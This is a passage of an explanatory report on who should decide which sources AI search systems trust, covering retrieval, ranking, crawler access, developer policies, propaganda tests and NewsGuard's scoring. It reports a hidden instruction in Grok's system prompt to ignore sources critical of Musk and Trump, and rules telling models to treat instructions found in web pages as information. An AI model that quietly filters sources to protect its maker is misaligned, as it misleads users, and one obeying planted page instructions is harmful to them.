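# Who should decide which sources an AI system treats as trustworthy

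## How an AI system comes to rely on one source and not another

Many AI systems can now search the web before they answer a question, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews (the written summaries that appear with Google's ordinary results). They use a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a language model first fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. On most questions the web offers far more pages than a model can use, so the system relies on a few. The selection depends partly on relevance and partly on somebody's judgement about which publishers are trustworthy, and people disagree about whose judgement it should be. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports that AI Overviews has over 2.5 billion monthly users and that AI Mode, the company's conversational search, has more than one billion.

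A *source rating*, a common tool for judging publishers, is a score or label for a whole outlet or website rather than a single article or claim. *Rating organisations*, such as the American company NewsGuard, publish these ratings under their own criteria. A source's *reliability* is how often its factual claims are accurate and whether it corrects its errors. Its *political lean* is where its content or audience sits on a political scale. The two are separate properties, so a left-wing or right-wing newspaper can be careful with facts while a site with no politics invents them.

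### From question to query

Suppose a voter asks whether Dana Whitlock, an invented candidate for a town council, voted to close the local library. There may be little authoritative material on this, perhaps only the council's minutes and one report in a weekly paper. This is a *data void*, a gap in the search results that weak sources fill. One such source is likely to be a *local-news lookalike*, a site designed to resemble a local newspaper and run for a political group or an undisclosed owner.

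The model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for programmers, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and otherwise answers from what it learned in training. A *deployer*, the organisation that offers an AI system to users, often using another company's model, can write instructions that make the model search more or less readily.

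Then the model rewrites the question. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then send narrower queries after it gets results. The user's location and saved memories can also affect the wording. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, repeatedly recorded ChatGPT's searches on up to 80 questions between March and July 2026. In the two settings they covered most fully, ChatGPT did not send the user's own wording in any observed run.

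Rewriting a question into search queries can already favour some sources. In a slower ChatGPT setting that searches in several rounds, 55% of the later queries used the operator that limits a search to a named website. If the query about Whitlock goes only to the town government's site, the system will find only the council's version. When the question was in Chinese, about 70% of runs in the newest setting searched in English only, which presumably made Chinese-language news sources unlikely to appear. The developer controls this step only loosely, because it trains the model that writes the queries but doesn't write them itself.

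### What the search can find

The queries go to an index, a searchable store of pages collected by automated programs called crawlers. An AI developer may keep its own index or rent access to somebody else's. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT search, it said the product used outside search providers and content supplied directly by partners, including the Associated Press, Reuters, News Corp and Le Monde. OpenAI says ChatGPT may pass queries from business and university customers to Microsoft's Bing. A search company the user never chose therefore makes some of the judgements about sources.

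Publishers also influence which sources an AI system uses. A website can post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. OpenAI keeps sites that block its search crawler out of ChatGPT's search answers, though they can still appear as navigational links, and it warns that the file may not apply when a user's request triggers a visit. Google includes a page in its AI features only if the page is in the ordinary search index and eligible to appear there with a snippet. In June 2026, after pressure from regulators, Google began testing a switch with some British sites that removes a site from the AI features without affecting its place in ordinary results. The *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), an order from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, requires Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content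 in generative AI.

These choices about access affect which sources an answer can draw on. If Whitlock's weekly paper blocks the crawler and the lookalike allows it, the system can't read the paper and will use the lookalike instead.

An AI search tool can cite a publisher's work even when the publisher blocks its crawler, and can fail to identify work covered by a licence. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, yet ChatGPT cited a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had a content deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the newspaper. The products have changed a good deal since then, so the rates are out of date, but copies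 of articles still circulate and a contract for access still doesn't guarantee citation.

### Ranking

The search ranks candidates largely by how well they match the query. A system can also apply a *source weight*, a number that raises or lowers a document's rank based on where it comes from. This weight can put the weekly paper's report above a lookalike's article that fits the query more closely. Whoever runs the search engine controls the ranking, and outsiders learn little about it. OpenAI describes "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information" and doesn't guarantee anyone a place.

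The order of search results has a large effect on which pages an AI system cites. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about American home internet service to a small OpenAI model with web search and logged what it fetched. On average, the model consulted 26 pages per question and cited three, and every page it cited came from its own search results. It cited 44% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. The exact figures may be different for questions about a council race, since these were shopping questions put to a small model. But the pattern of citing only a small share of candidate pages seems fairly general. Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidate pages and 6.5 cited ones per answer in ChatGPT's newest setting.

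The candidate pages also vary from run to run. When Jiang and colleagues ran the same question twenty times, 44.5% of the candidate pages in that setting appeared in only one run. Two voters who ask about Whitlock on the same evening may get answers based on different pages, though the websites those pages come from vary less.

### Instructions and lists

Alongside the retrieved pages, the model receives a *system prompt*, written instructions that the developer or deployer places ahead of the conversation. A single line in it can rule out a class of sources. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the instruction and said that one employee had added it without asking anyone. That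 July, according to Fortune (2025), a new version of the prompt contained an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

Outsiders caught the first of those lines because xAI had left its prompts public. Anthropic's *System prompts* includes a version that Claude uses in some chats with web search off, but Anthropic does not publish the versions for chats with search on, where an instruction about sources would matter most.

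Developers and deployers can also use lists of sources. An *allow-list* contains the only sources a system may use, or the ones it is instructed to prefer, and a *block-list* contains sources it may not use. Anthropic's search tool accepts either kind as a software setting, so a library service could limit Claude's search results to government sites and two newspapers.

Listing trusted sources in the prompt has a much weaker effect. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested a state-funded Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union, ahead of the country's August 2026 referendum on reopening accession talks. They ran 287 questions with and without a list of trusted domains in the prompt. The list raised the share of citations that went to listed domains from 12% to 21%. This share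 shows how closely the service followed the list, but it doesn't directly measure source quality, since an unlisted site can also be good. Still, writing a list of sources into a system's instructions probably does little to determine which ones it uses.

### The model's own reading

The model now has the excerpts, which may conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) presented models with contradictory statements and varied the source attached to each. The models favoured governments over newspapers, newspapers over individuals, and popular sources over less popular ones. So if the council's minutes and the weekly paper disagree about Whitlock, the model will tend to favour the minutes. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that where different models have strong preferences among sources, their rankings tend to agree, and that the preferences shift with context. Models can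 acquire these preferences through training, without anyone writing a rule.

It is less clear how much an outlet's name matters when sources do not directly contradict each other. Chen and Koudas tested product comparisons with publishers' names hidden and with them shown. Showing the names changed the OpenAI model's rankings only 1.3 times as much as rerunning the same prompt did. The name may matter most when two sources contradict each other and the model has little else to judge them by. Position also affected the OpenAI model, which cited the same source in 60% of its answers when that source came first among eight and in 43% when it came last. A Google model showed no such effect. The developer is responsible for these habits in the sense that its training produced them, but it did not necessarily choose them.

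### What the reader sees

AI systems can attach links to their answers. Anthropic's tool gives each citation the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text, and ChatGPT offers a Sources button. The developer decides what else appears beside a link, such as a rating or a note on who owns the site, and so can a deployer that builds its own product on the model. Users have a small say. Google's Preferred Sources setting lets them pick websites they want to see more prominently in AI Overviews and AI Mode. A rating or ownership note can at most show that the publisher is trustworthy. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that a link may not support the sentence it is attached to.

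### Judging a source and judging a claim

Ratings, weights and lists all apply to sources, but the voter wants to know whether one claim is true. A source's rating can mislead about a particular claim in either direction. In 2004 the New York Times, which most rating schemes would place high, acknowledged that some of its reporting on Iraqi weapons had not been as rigorous as it should have been. In 2007 the National Enquirer, a supermarket tabloid, reported that the presidential candidate John Edwards was having an affair. Edwards denied it, then admitted it the following year.

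A source rating works like a base rate: it gives the odds before anyone has looked at the particular story. The Icelandic reviewers, five social-science students with a background in European affairs, could object to any source an answer cited. They objected to 10% of the citations to Esbvaktin, a fact-checking site whose own classification of domains had supplied the trusted list, and to more than half of those to the most criticised tabloid-style site. The wide gap is useful, but the reviewers still objected to some citations to the trusted site and often accepted those to the tabloid.

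Checking every claim would take a lot of work, since an answer may contain dozens. It would also require deciding which sources to trust. To check what the weekly paper wrote about Whitlock, a system needs another document and a reason to believe it. Suppose the minutes record an abstention, which the paper reported as a yes vote and the lookalike reported correctly. A system that goes by ratings alone repeats the paper's mistake. One that opens the minutes avoids it, but only because it has already judged minutes to be better evidence than a news report.

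Relevance can't replace either kind of judgement. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of AI agents, assembled search results for questions about that year's American midterm elections. For the question about recent stories on the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, the results included an article that was on topic but wrongly attributed views about 9/11 to him.

### Why the choice weighs more than in ordinary search

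An ordinary search engine's ranking also reflects judgements about sources, but it gives the reader a list. The voter sees the weekly paper, the council and an unfamiliar site side by side, and can open two of them. An AI answer merges its sources into one text, and the reader mostly can't see the pages that were left out. A quick Google search doesn't reveal them either. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT's model retrieved were missing from Google's top fifty results for the same queries. Google's own products also differ in the sources they use. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites a comparison by Grossman and colleagues, over 11,500 queries, in which the sources behind ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini had an average overlap below 0.2, where 1 means identical sets.

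An answer's prose also gives readers little sign that its sources are questionable. In the Icelandic test, reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web-search answers they read (65 of 187), but those answers were not significantly worse than the rest at addressing the question, reading well or avoiding invented material. None of the 287 web-search answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, and someone reading a single answer could not have noticed the omission.

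Einarsson and colleagues note that people were never reliable judges of online credibility, even with a list of search results in front of them, so less has been lost than it may seem. In the Tow Center's test, the eight tools misidentified more than 60% of news excerpts that a plain Google search would have traced within three results. Einarsson and colleagues think this kind of miscitation is becoming less of a problem, but they argue that better citations do not by themselves improve the quality of the sources. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites a survey in which about half of the adults who get news from chatbots said they had come across information they believed inaccurate, and about a third found it hard to tell what was true.

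### The candidates

Five kinds of decision-maker have a serious claim to choose which sources an AI system trusts. AI developers, who build the ranking and train the model, could set the standards. Professional rating organisations could supply scores from trained staff who apply published criteria. Open communities, such as Wikipedia's editors, could decide by discussion which outlets deserve trust, or the public could decide by survey. Users could pick their own sources, and deployers could approve a list for the service they run. Governments could make rules on which sources a system must carry, favour or disclose.

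## The case for leaving the choice to the AI developer

The developer already makes many of these choices, and the argument for leaving it in charge begins with responsibility. When an answer relies on a bad source, people blame the company whose name is on the product and sometimes sue it, which gives the company some reason to care about its sources. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google for defamation, alleging that an AI Overview had wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its aims.

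The developer can also judge a source differently depending on the question, which a single rating for a whole outlet can't do. The town council's website is the best source for how Dana Whitlock voted, but a poor one for whether the council broke its own spending rules. Askell and Carlsmith make a general version of this argument in *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses to shape its models in training. They grant that clear rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but argue that rules often fail to anticipate a situation and that a model following them rigidly can then do badly. They prefer to explain the considerations to Claude and trust its judgement, as people trust an experienced professional to work without a checklist.

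In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that an AI tool had found and summarised a Turkish-language page that was the only rebuttal to some false stories. A list of approved English-language outlets would have excluded that page.

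Developers can adjust which sources a model relies on for whole fields as well as single questions. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced healthcare settings for programmers that let its models search a separate index of medical evidence, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

A developer can also act faster than an outside body. It can change an instruction within hours of learning about a problem, while an outside body has to gather evidence, publish a new rating and wait for the developer to load it. After NPR showed Microsoft some queries that its search engine, Bing, had handled badly, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. This is rather weak evidence for the developer's side, because Microsoft was dealing with questions a journalist had sent it, and switching off a summary doesn't improve the choice of sources for the next question.

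The last argument is that American courts have often treated selecting and ranking other people's material as a form of editing. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal court in New York dismissed a suit by democracy activists who said that the Chinese search engine Baidu had kept their writing out of its American results. The judge held that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choices as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that social media platforms make protected expressive choices when they compile and curate users' posts.

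Neither case was about a language model, and the legal argument fits awkwardly with the argument from context. Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion in *Moody* whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI tool. If nobody at the company decided to prefer the council's minutes to the weekly paper, that preference is harder to call an editor's decision. A developer may therefore have a stronger claim to editorial freedom for a written source policy than for preferences its model picked up in training.

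### What developers have published

When NPR asked about its results, OpenAI pointed to the latest Model Spec, which tells the assistant to "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. That instruction doesn't specify which sources are reliable or how the model should identify them. OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 edition that the public text "may not include every detail" of what the company wants, and that its models don't yet fully follow the text. OpenAI can also add instructions through system messages that users may not know about. It promises further transparency when these instructions significantly change the model's behaviour, especially where people's fundamental rights are at stake.

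The Spec changes fairly often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 18 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "Why did Whitlock vote to close the library?" when Whitlock didn't vote to close it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude may reasonably trust the output of well-established programming tools but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". It adds that Anthropic might write separate guidelines on how to "evaluate and weight search results with differing levels of reliability", which would be the closest thing to a source policy. Anthropic says it may publish some of its guidelines and use others mainly in training, without publishing them broadly, so outsiders can't tell whether guidelines on search results exist.

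Both companies also tell their models to treat instructions on a web page as information, not as orders. Readers could easily mistake this security rule for a rule about which sources to trust. It should stop a local-news lookalike from ordering the model to cite it, but it doesn't stop the model from accepting the lookalike's story about Whitlock.

Google has published far more detail in its *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines*, which are instructions for the thousands of people it pays to grade search results. Raters consider a page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, with trust the most important, and apply stricter standards to pages that could affect someone's health, money or safety. They also look up what independent sources say about a website, so Google's own procedure relies partly on outside opinion. Google says that it uses the grades to test changes to its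 search engine and that a grade doesn't directly change a page's ranking. The guidelines therefore describe the results Google wants, but not the signals and weights that produce them.

An editor who wanted to know why an AI system prefers a rival paper wouldn't find the answer in any of these documents.

### Whether models can tell good outlets from bad

Even a well-written source policy depends on the model's ability to apply it. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets. The models' ratings had a moderate average correlation of 0.50 with those of human experts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relationship. Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, while smaller ones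 made more mistakes. Declining is probably better, but it leaves obscure sites unrated, and Whitlock's voter most needs help with those.

In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru and colleagues compared six models' ratings of websites with experts' ratings and examined the models' explanations. They argue that models can reach verdicts similar to an expert's by picking up patterns of wording, without weighing evidence as an expert would. Manipulative or emotionally charged language was a key signal of a low-credibility site. That signal would presumably be less useful for detecting a fake local news site that copies the plain style of a real paper.

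Rating an outlet on request is also a different task from choosing pages during a search. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the second task by running 100 questions, ranging from shopping to contested public issues, through eight language models with search, three AI search tools and Google. The researchers scored each of the 3,996 pages returned from one to five on eight measures: relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness, clear ownership, an accountable author, the standing of the website, and a readable layout. The overall score, out of 100, gives more weight to the first three.

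| System | Overall score (of 100) | Factual accuracy (of 5) | Standing of website (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 4.77 | 4.74 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.51 | 4.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.22 | 4.08 |
| Google, top five results | 79.9 | 4.22 | 4.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 4.13 | 3.99 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 4.08 | 4.18 |

GPT-5's large lead suggests that a developer can get a model to favour accountable, well-regarded sites. But only GPT-5 and Grok, of the eight language models, did better than a plain Google search on factual accuracy and the standing of the website. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the ranking is of historical interest, but the differences between companies show how much depends on which developer makes the choice.

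The scores come from another language model, which Jin and colleagues calibrated on 45 pages graded by two graduate students. It differed from the students by around half a point on most measures and by 0.9 on freshness. Second and last place in the full table are about five points apart out of 100, or a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so the order below GPT-5 may not mean much. One of the researchers also works at GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

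In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers connected two DeepSeek models, one that reasons step by step and one that doesn't, to a weak search tool. The sources scored 70.1 with the simpler model and 75.8 with the reasoning model. In a laptop-shopping question that the researchers examined closely, the weak tool returned biased pages and pages that covered only one of the buyer's requirements. The simpler model accepted them, whereas the reasoning model identified the gap and searched again. With a better search tool, though, the sources scored 76.0 with the simpler model and 74.1 with the reasoning model. Good judgement in the model and good search can each make up for weakness in the other.

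### The propaganda test

NPR's experiment with NewsGuard tested models on a harder case, in which false reports had been deliberately spread online. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions for each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

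NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing in the body, and reached the right conclusion. The six chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines. For this comparison NPR counted only complete failures, meaning chatbot answers that didn't challenge the story at all and first pages of search results on which every relevant link repeated it uncritically. The test was lenient on the search engines, since one good link on the page was enough to pass.

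The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and failed completely more often than the links beneath them. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of those they covered, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. So developers can take very different levels of care, even when their products answer the same question from the same web. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures contained useful context and links.

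The test gives less support to the idea that chatbots are good at avoiding bad sources. They linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines did. Their advantage seems to be that they read such sources sceptically, but that skill has limits. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled it, or there may have been little else to find on those questions. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Thirty answers from one chatbot are too few to show which explanation is right.

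Meta AI made the more basic mistake of attributing a claim about Ukrainian soldiers overstaying in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. A high rating for Le Point would have made this worse, because the model had misidentified the source.

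Chatbots may have improved at this. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reported an earlier NewsGuard test in which ten chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in 32% of their answers to 57 prompts, often citing fake local news sites as reliable. The two tests used different questions, chatbots and scoring, so the difference between their results doesn't establish a trend. Both also relied on NewsGuard to identify the false stories, so developers can cite the 2026 result as evidence of good judgement only because an outside organisation had checked those stories.

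### What publishers let the developer use

Even a developer with excellent judgement can't choose a page it can't read, and the more careful publishers appear to block crawlers most often.

PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026) summarises a study of 27 AI crawlers and 153 American news and political sites. Dewey Square Group, a Washington public affairs firm, did the research and sorted the sites by political lean and factual record, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Centre-left sites were less than 40% open to the crawlers, while far-right sites were nearly 80% open. Sites with a very low factual rating were about 90% open, and sites with a high rating were less than 50% open. The median centre-left outlet blocked all of the seven most important crawlers, while the median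 conservative or far-right outlet blocked none of them.

The study covers crawlers that gather training data. If the same pattern held for live search, even a developer with no political preference would draw disproportionately on less accurate and more conservative sites. But companies such as OpenAI run separate crawlers for training and for search, and a newspaper can block the first and admit the second. The developer can also give poor material less weight after collecting it. The study's sponsors accept that later training may offset some of the imbalance, but complain that companies disclose too little for anyone to check.

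AI companies can regain access to some of the closed sites through licences. The same study counted about a dozen major public deals between AI companies and publishers, covering more than 50 publications from across the political spectrum. An outlet that blocks crawlers enters the training data mainly through such deals. Its inclusion then depends on price as well as reliability, and a small weekly paper like the one covering Whitlock probably has nobody to negotiate for it.

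Paywalls keep less news out of AI answers than one might expect. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), a McGill University study, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with web search on, by asking about 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026. The answers covered the content of paywalled articles 64% of the time and free ones 70%. The model had usually found the paywalled story free elsewhere, but in some logged cases it cited the paywalled address directly and reproduced long passages word for word.

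The finding somewhat weakens the idea that blocked access distorts answers, at least for national stories that several outlets cover. It is less reassuring for exclusive or local reporting, because Bridgman and Owen sampled only national outlets, and a story that only one weekly paper carries isn't available free elsewhere.

There is little evidence on whether licensed partners get cited more often. No Canadian news organisation had a licensing deal comparable to those in the United States and Britain, and the major Canadian publishers were suing AI companies, yet 52% of the answers in the McGill test linked to a Canadian news site. So publishers can be cited without a licence. The San Francisco Chronicle did poorly in the Tow Center test despite its content deal, which suggests that a licence doesn't guarantee citation either. Neither result shows whether a deal makes citation more likely.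 To find out, someone would have to measure how often outlets were cited before and after they signed, and compare the change with that at similar outlets that didn't sign.

The developer has much more control over whether readers learn where the reporting came from. Bridgman and Owen found that answers named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time, ranging from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT. When the researchers explicitly asked for sources, the rate rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude. The models were able to name their sources, and Bridgman and Owen call the gap a design choice. This counts against the argument from responsibility, since a company that wants readers to trust its choice of sources could easily name them.

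### Secrecy and the small number of firms

Developers have a fair reason to keep some of their methods private. If they published how they weight sources, someone running a network of lookalike sites would learn what to imitate to raise a page's rank. Outsiders can still judge a system by its answers, as NPR and Jin and colleagues did without inside access.

Tests of this kind measure the result but don't show what caused it. Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 uses an internal screening process that favors authoritative sites, but they infer this from its scores. The cause could equally be training, the search index or a list of sites. An editor whose publication has vanished from the answers needs to know which it is, because each has a different remedy.

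A developer could keep secret the exact weights it gives to sources and still say whether it uses lists of sites, where it got them, whether paying partners receive any preference and how a publisher can appeal. A spammer would learn little from any of this. Askell and Carlsmith think that firm rules make most sense when errors are severe, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. People already manipulate web sources for money and political gain, so by that reasoning Anthropic's own document supports at least a few fixed rules about sources.

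A second worry is that a handful of companies would decide what counts as a trustworthy source for most people who use AI. The usual reply is that competition would constrain them. OpenAI expects businesses that impose overly restrictive rules on their users to do worse in an open market, and the same might be true of developers. Ordinary web search was also concentrated, with Google handling most of the world's queries.

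However, rival models seem to rate sources similarly. In Yang and Menczer's test, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another, compared with 0.50 with human experts' ratings. A reader who leaves one chatbot over its sources may find much the same ones at the next. Competition also works only if users notice poor sources and mind them. In a study of AI Search Arena, where people compare answers from different AI search systems, the quality of the cited news outlets made no significant difference to which answers they preferred. A developer would probably lose users over an embarrassing falsehood, but is unlikely to lose them over a slow drift towards weaker sources.

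### Commercial interest

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. Even if a developer is sincere about this, it has dealings with the outlets it is supposed to judge. It pays some of them for content, others are suing it, and many report on its products, accidents and executives. In a crude example of what can go wrong, Grok was briefly instructed to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk, whose company built it. A small preference for licensed partners would be subtler. It could have an innocent technical cause, such as cleaner text, and no reader would detect it.

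Newspapers face a similar conflict of interest when they report on their owners and advertisers. They have managed it, with mixed success, by separating the newsroom from the business side and disclosing the connection in the article. A developer could likewise keep its source-quality team out of licensing and add a note beside any citation of a commercial partner, but it would still be judging sources in which it has an interest. The argument from context is strong for ordinary questions, where the company has no stake in whether the answer relies on the council's minutes or the weekly paper. It is weakest for outlets that the company pays, fights in court or would rather people didn't read, and an independent judgement of those outlets would be worth more than the developer's own.

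## The case for professional rating organisations

Professional rating organisations can judge an AI developer's commercial partners independently, which the developer can't do itself. Supporters argue that judging a news outlet takes skill, and that trained people should do it using public criteria. They think an outlet should have a chance to reply before the rater publishes a bad rating. They also value keeping the rater separate from the developer, because a rater that doesn't sell the AI's answers has no AI product of its own to protect.

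NewsGuard, founded in 2018 by the American journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, defends its ratings in its lawsuit against the Federal Trade Commission. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that neither governments nor "unknown and unaccountable algorithms" should decide what news people consume. The company wants people to decide for themselves, with ratings whose reasons they can read.

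Scale is another argument for rating organisations. NewsGuard cites an industry estimate that an average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, far more than an advertiser could check. A company that builds AI search has the same problem with many more pages. If one team assesses an outlet properly, every advertiser, library and AI company can reuse the work.

Editors can also use a published rating to see what to fix, which no developer's source policy lets them do. NewsGuard says that more than 2,000 websites have improved their transparency or credibility after dealing with its analysts. This is the company's own count, and some of those improvements may be as small as adding a line that names the owner.

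### How NewsGuard scores an outlet

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine criteria worth 100 points in total. A site receives either all the points for a criterion or none. The table applies the criteria to the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site that described its rating in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*.

| Criterion | Points available | Free Beacon |
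|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | 0 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 0 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 |
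| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** |

The Free Beacon names its owner only on its terms of service page, and NewsGuard gives no credit for a disclosure that ordinary readers are unlikely to find. The site lost the opinion points because it advances a conservative point of view without telling readers that it does so. Both failures are about disclosure, so the site could presumably go from 80 to 100 by adding two statements to its "about" page, without changing any articles.

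A score of 75 to 99 earns the label "generally credible", and 60 to 74 earns "credible with exceptions". NewsGuard calls a site unreliable and advises caution if it scores below 60, and advises maximum caution below 40. The icon used to be green for scores of 60 or above and red for lower scores. According to NewsGuard's *Note to Users*, it now shows the number instead, but the scoring hasn't changed.

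The all-or-nothing rule can produce odd totals. An accurate site that fails only the four transparency criteria (ownership, advertising, who is in charge and who writes) still scores 75. A site that fails the criterion on false content can fail the one on responsible reporting for that reason alone, which would leave it with 60 if it passed everything else. It would probably also lose the points for corrections, which would bring it down to 47.5. NewsGuard accepts that partial credit would sometimes be more precise but says it isn't feasible when people are rating thousands of sites.

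NewsGuard publishes its criteria, but applying them still takes judgement. The 22-point criterion depends on whether NewsGuard thinks a visitor "risks being significantly misled on important topics". China Daily, which the Chinese state owns, passes it and scores 44.5 overall, but would score 22.5 without those points. Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Washington Free Beacon that the paper's false claims weren't frequent enough to fail it. He conceded that some Chinese falsehoods may escape, because NewsGuard counts a claim as false only when clear evidence contradicts it, and the state controls the evidence. He thought guessing would be worse, and that seems right. But the score therefore partly reflects how easy an outlet's claims are to disprove, and anyone loading it into a search system should know this.

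Before NewsGuard publishes a site's score, an analyst contacts the site if it seems likely to fail a criterion. The site's relevant comments go into the "Nutrition Label", a written report that explains the score. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review the label, which names the people who wrote and edited it. An outlet that still disagrees can complain, and NewsGuard publishes the complaint. The process doesn't include an appeal to anyone outside the company.

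The Free Beacon's own complaint led NewsGuard to remove an example from its label for the site. NewsGuard had written in the label that the site occasionally published false information, and its one example was an article about a voter-registration group's partnership with a medical-records company. The newspaper pointed NewsGuard to pages from the group's parent organisation that described the partnership. Skibinski didn't concede a factual error, and said he had seen no evidence that the records company had added the feature. The site's score stayed at 80 because the example had never counted towards it. By the newspaper's account, the complaints process worked, but only after earlier reviews had let a doubtful accusation through.

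NewsGuard aims to review every site at least once a year, and sooner if the owner or the site's practices change. It says it has hired about 50 journalists as analysts. According to its court complaint, it has rated 38,742 sources, including 12,765 websites. To review just the websites every year, each analyst would have to cover about 255, or roughly one each working day. A day may be enough to recheck a familiar newspaper's ownership page and corrections, but it leaves little time to check the facts in its articles.

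Outlets do not pay NewsGuard to be rated, and its ethics policy forbids such payments. The company sells personal subscriptions for $4.95 a month and licenses its data to businesses. Much of its business comes from firms that advise advertisers and from AI companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026). A small part of its past revenue came from American government agencies that licensed data on foreign disinformation, but NewsGuard says it has signed no contract with the US government since 2021.

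### Other schemes, and the difference between a score and a certificate

Five other professional schemes differ from NewsGuard in both what they measure and how. The table describes them as of about 2025, with approximate coverage.

| Scheme | What it measures | Who judges | Coverage | Funding | Can an outlet appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Political lean and factual record | Its founder, Dave Van Zandt, and a small team | Around 10,000 sources | Advertising, donations, memberships, data licences | It can send evidence and ask for a correction |
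| Ad Fontes Media | Reliability and political lean, from samples of articles and episodes | Panels of three analysts: one left-leaning, one right-leaning, one centrist | Several thousand websites, podcasts and programmes, mostly American | Business licences, subscriptions, investors | It can contact the company, but has no standard right of reply before a score appears |
| AllSides | Political lean only | Politically mixed panels of editors, and surveys of the public | More than 1,000 outlets and writers, mostly American | Memberships, advertising, investors, services | Anyone can dispute a rating, which may prompt a review |
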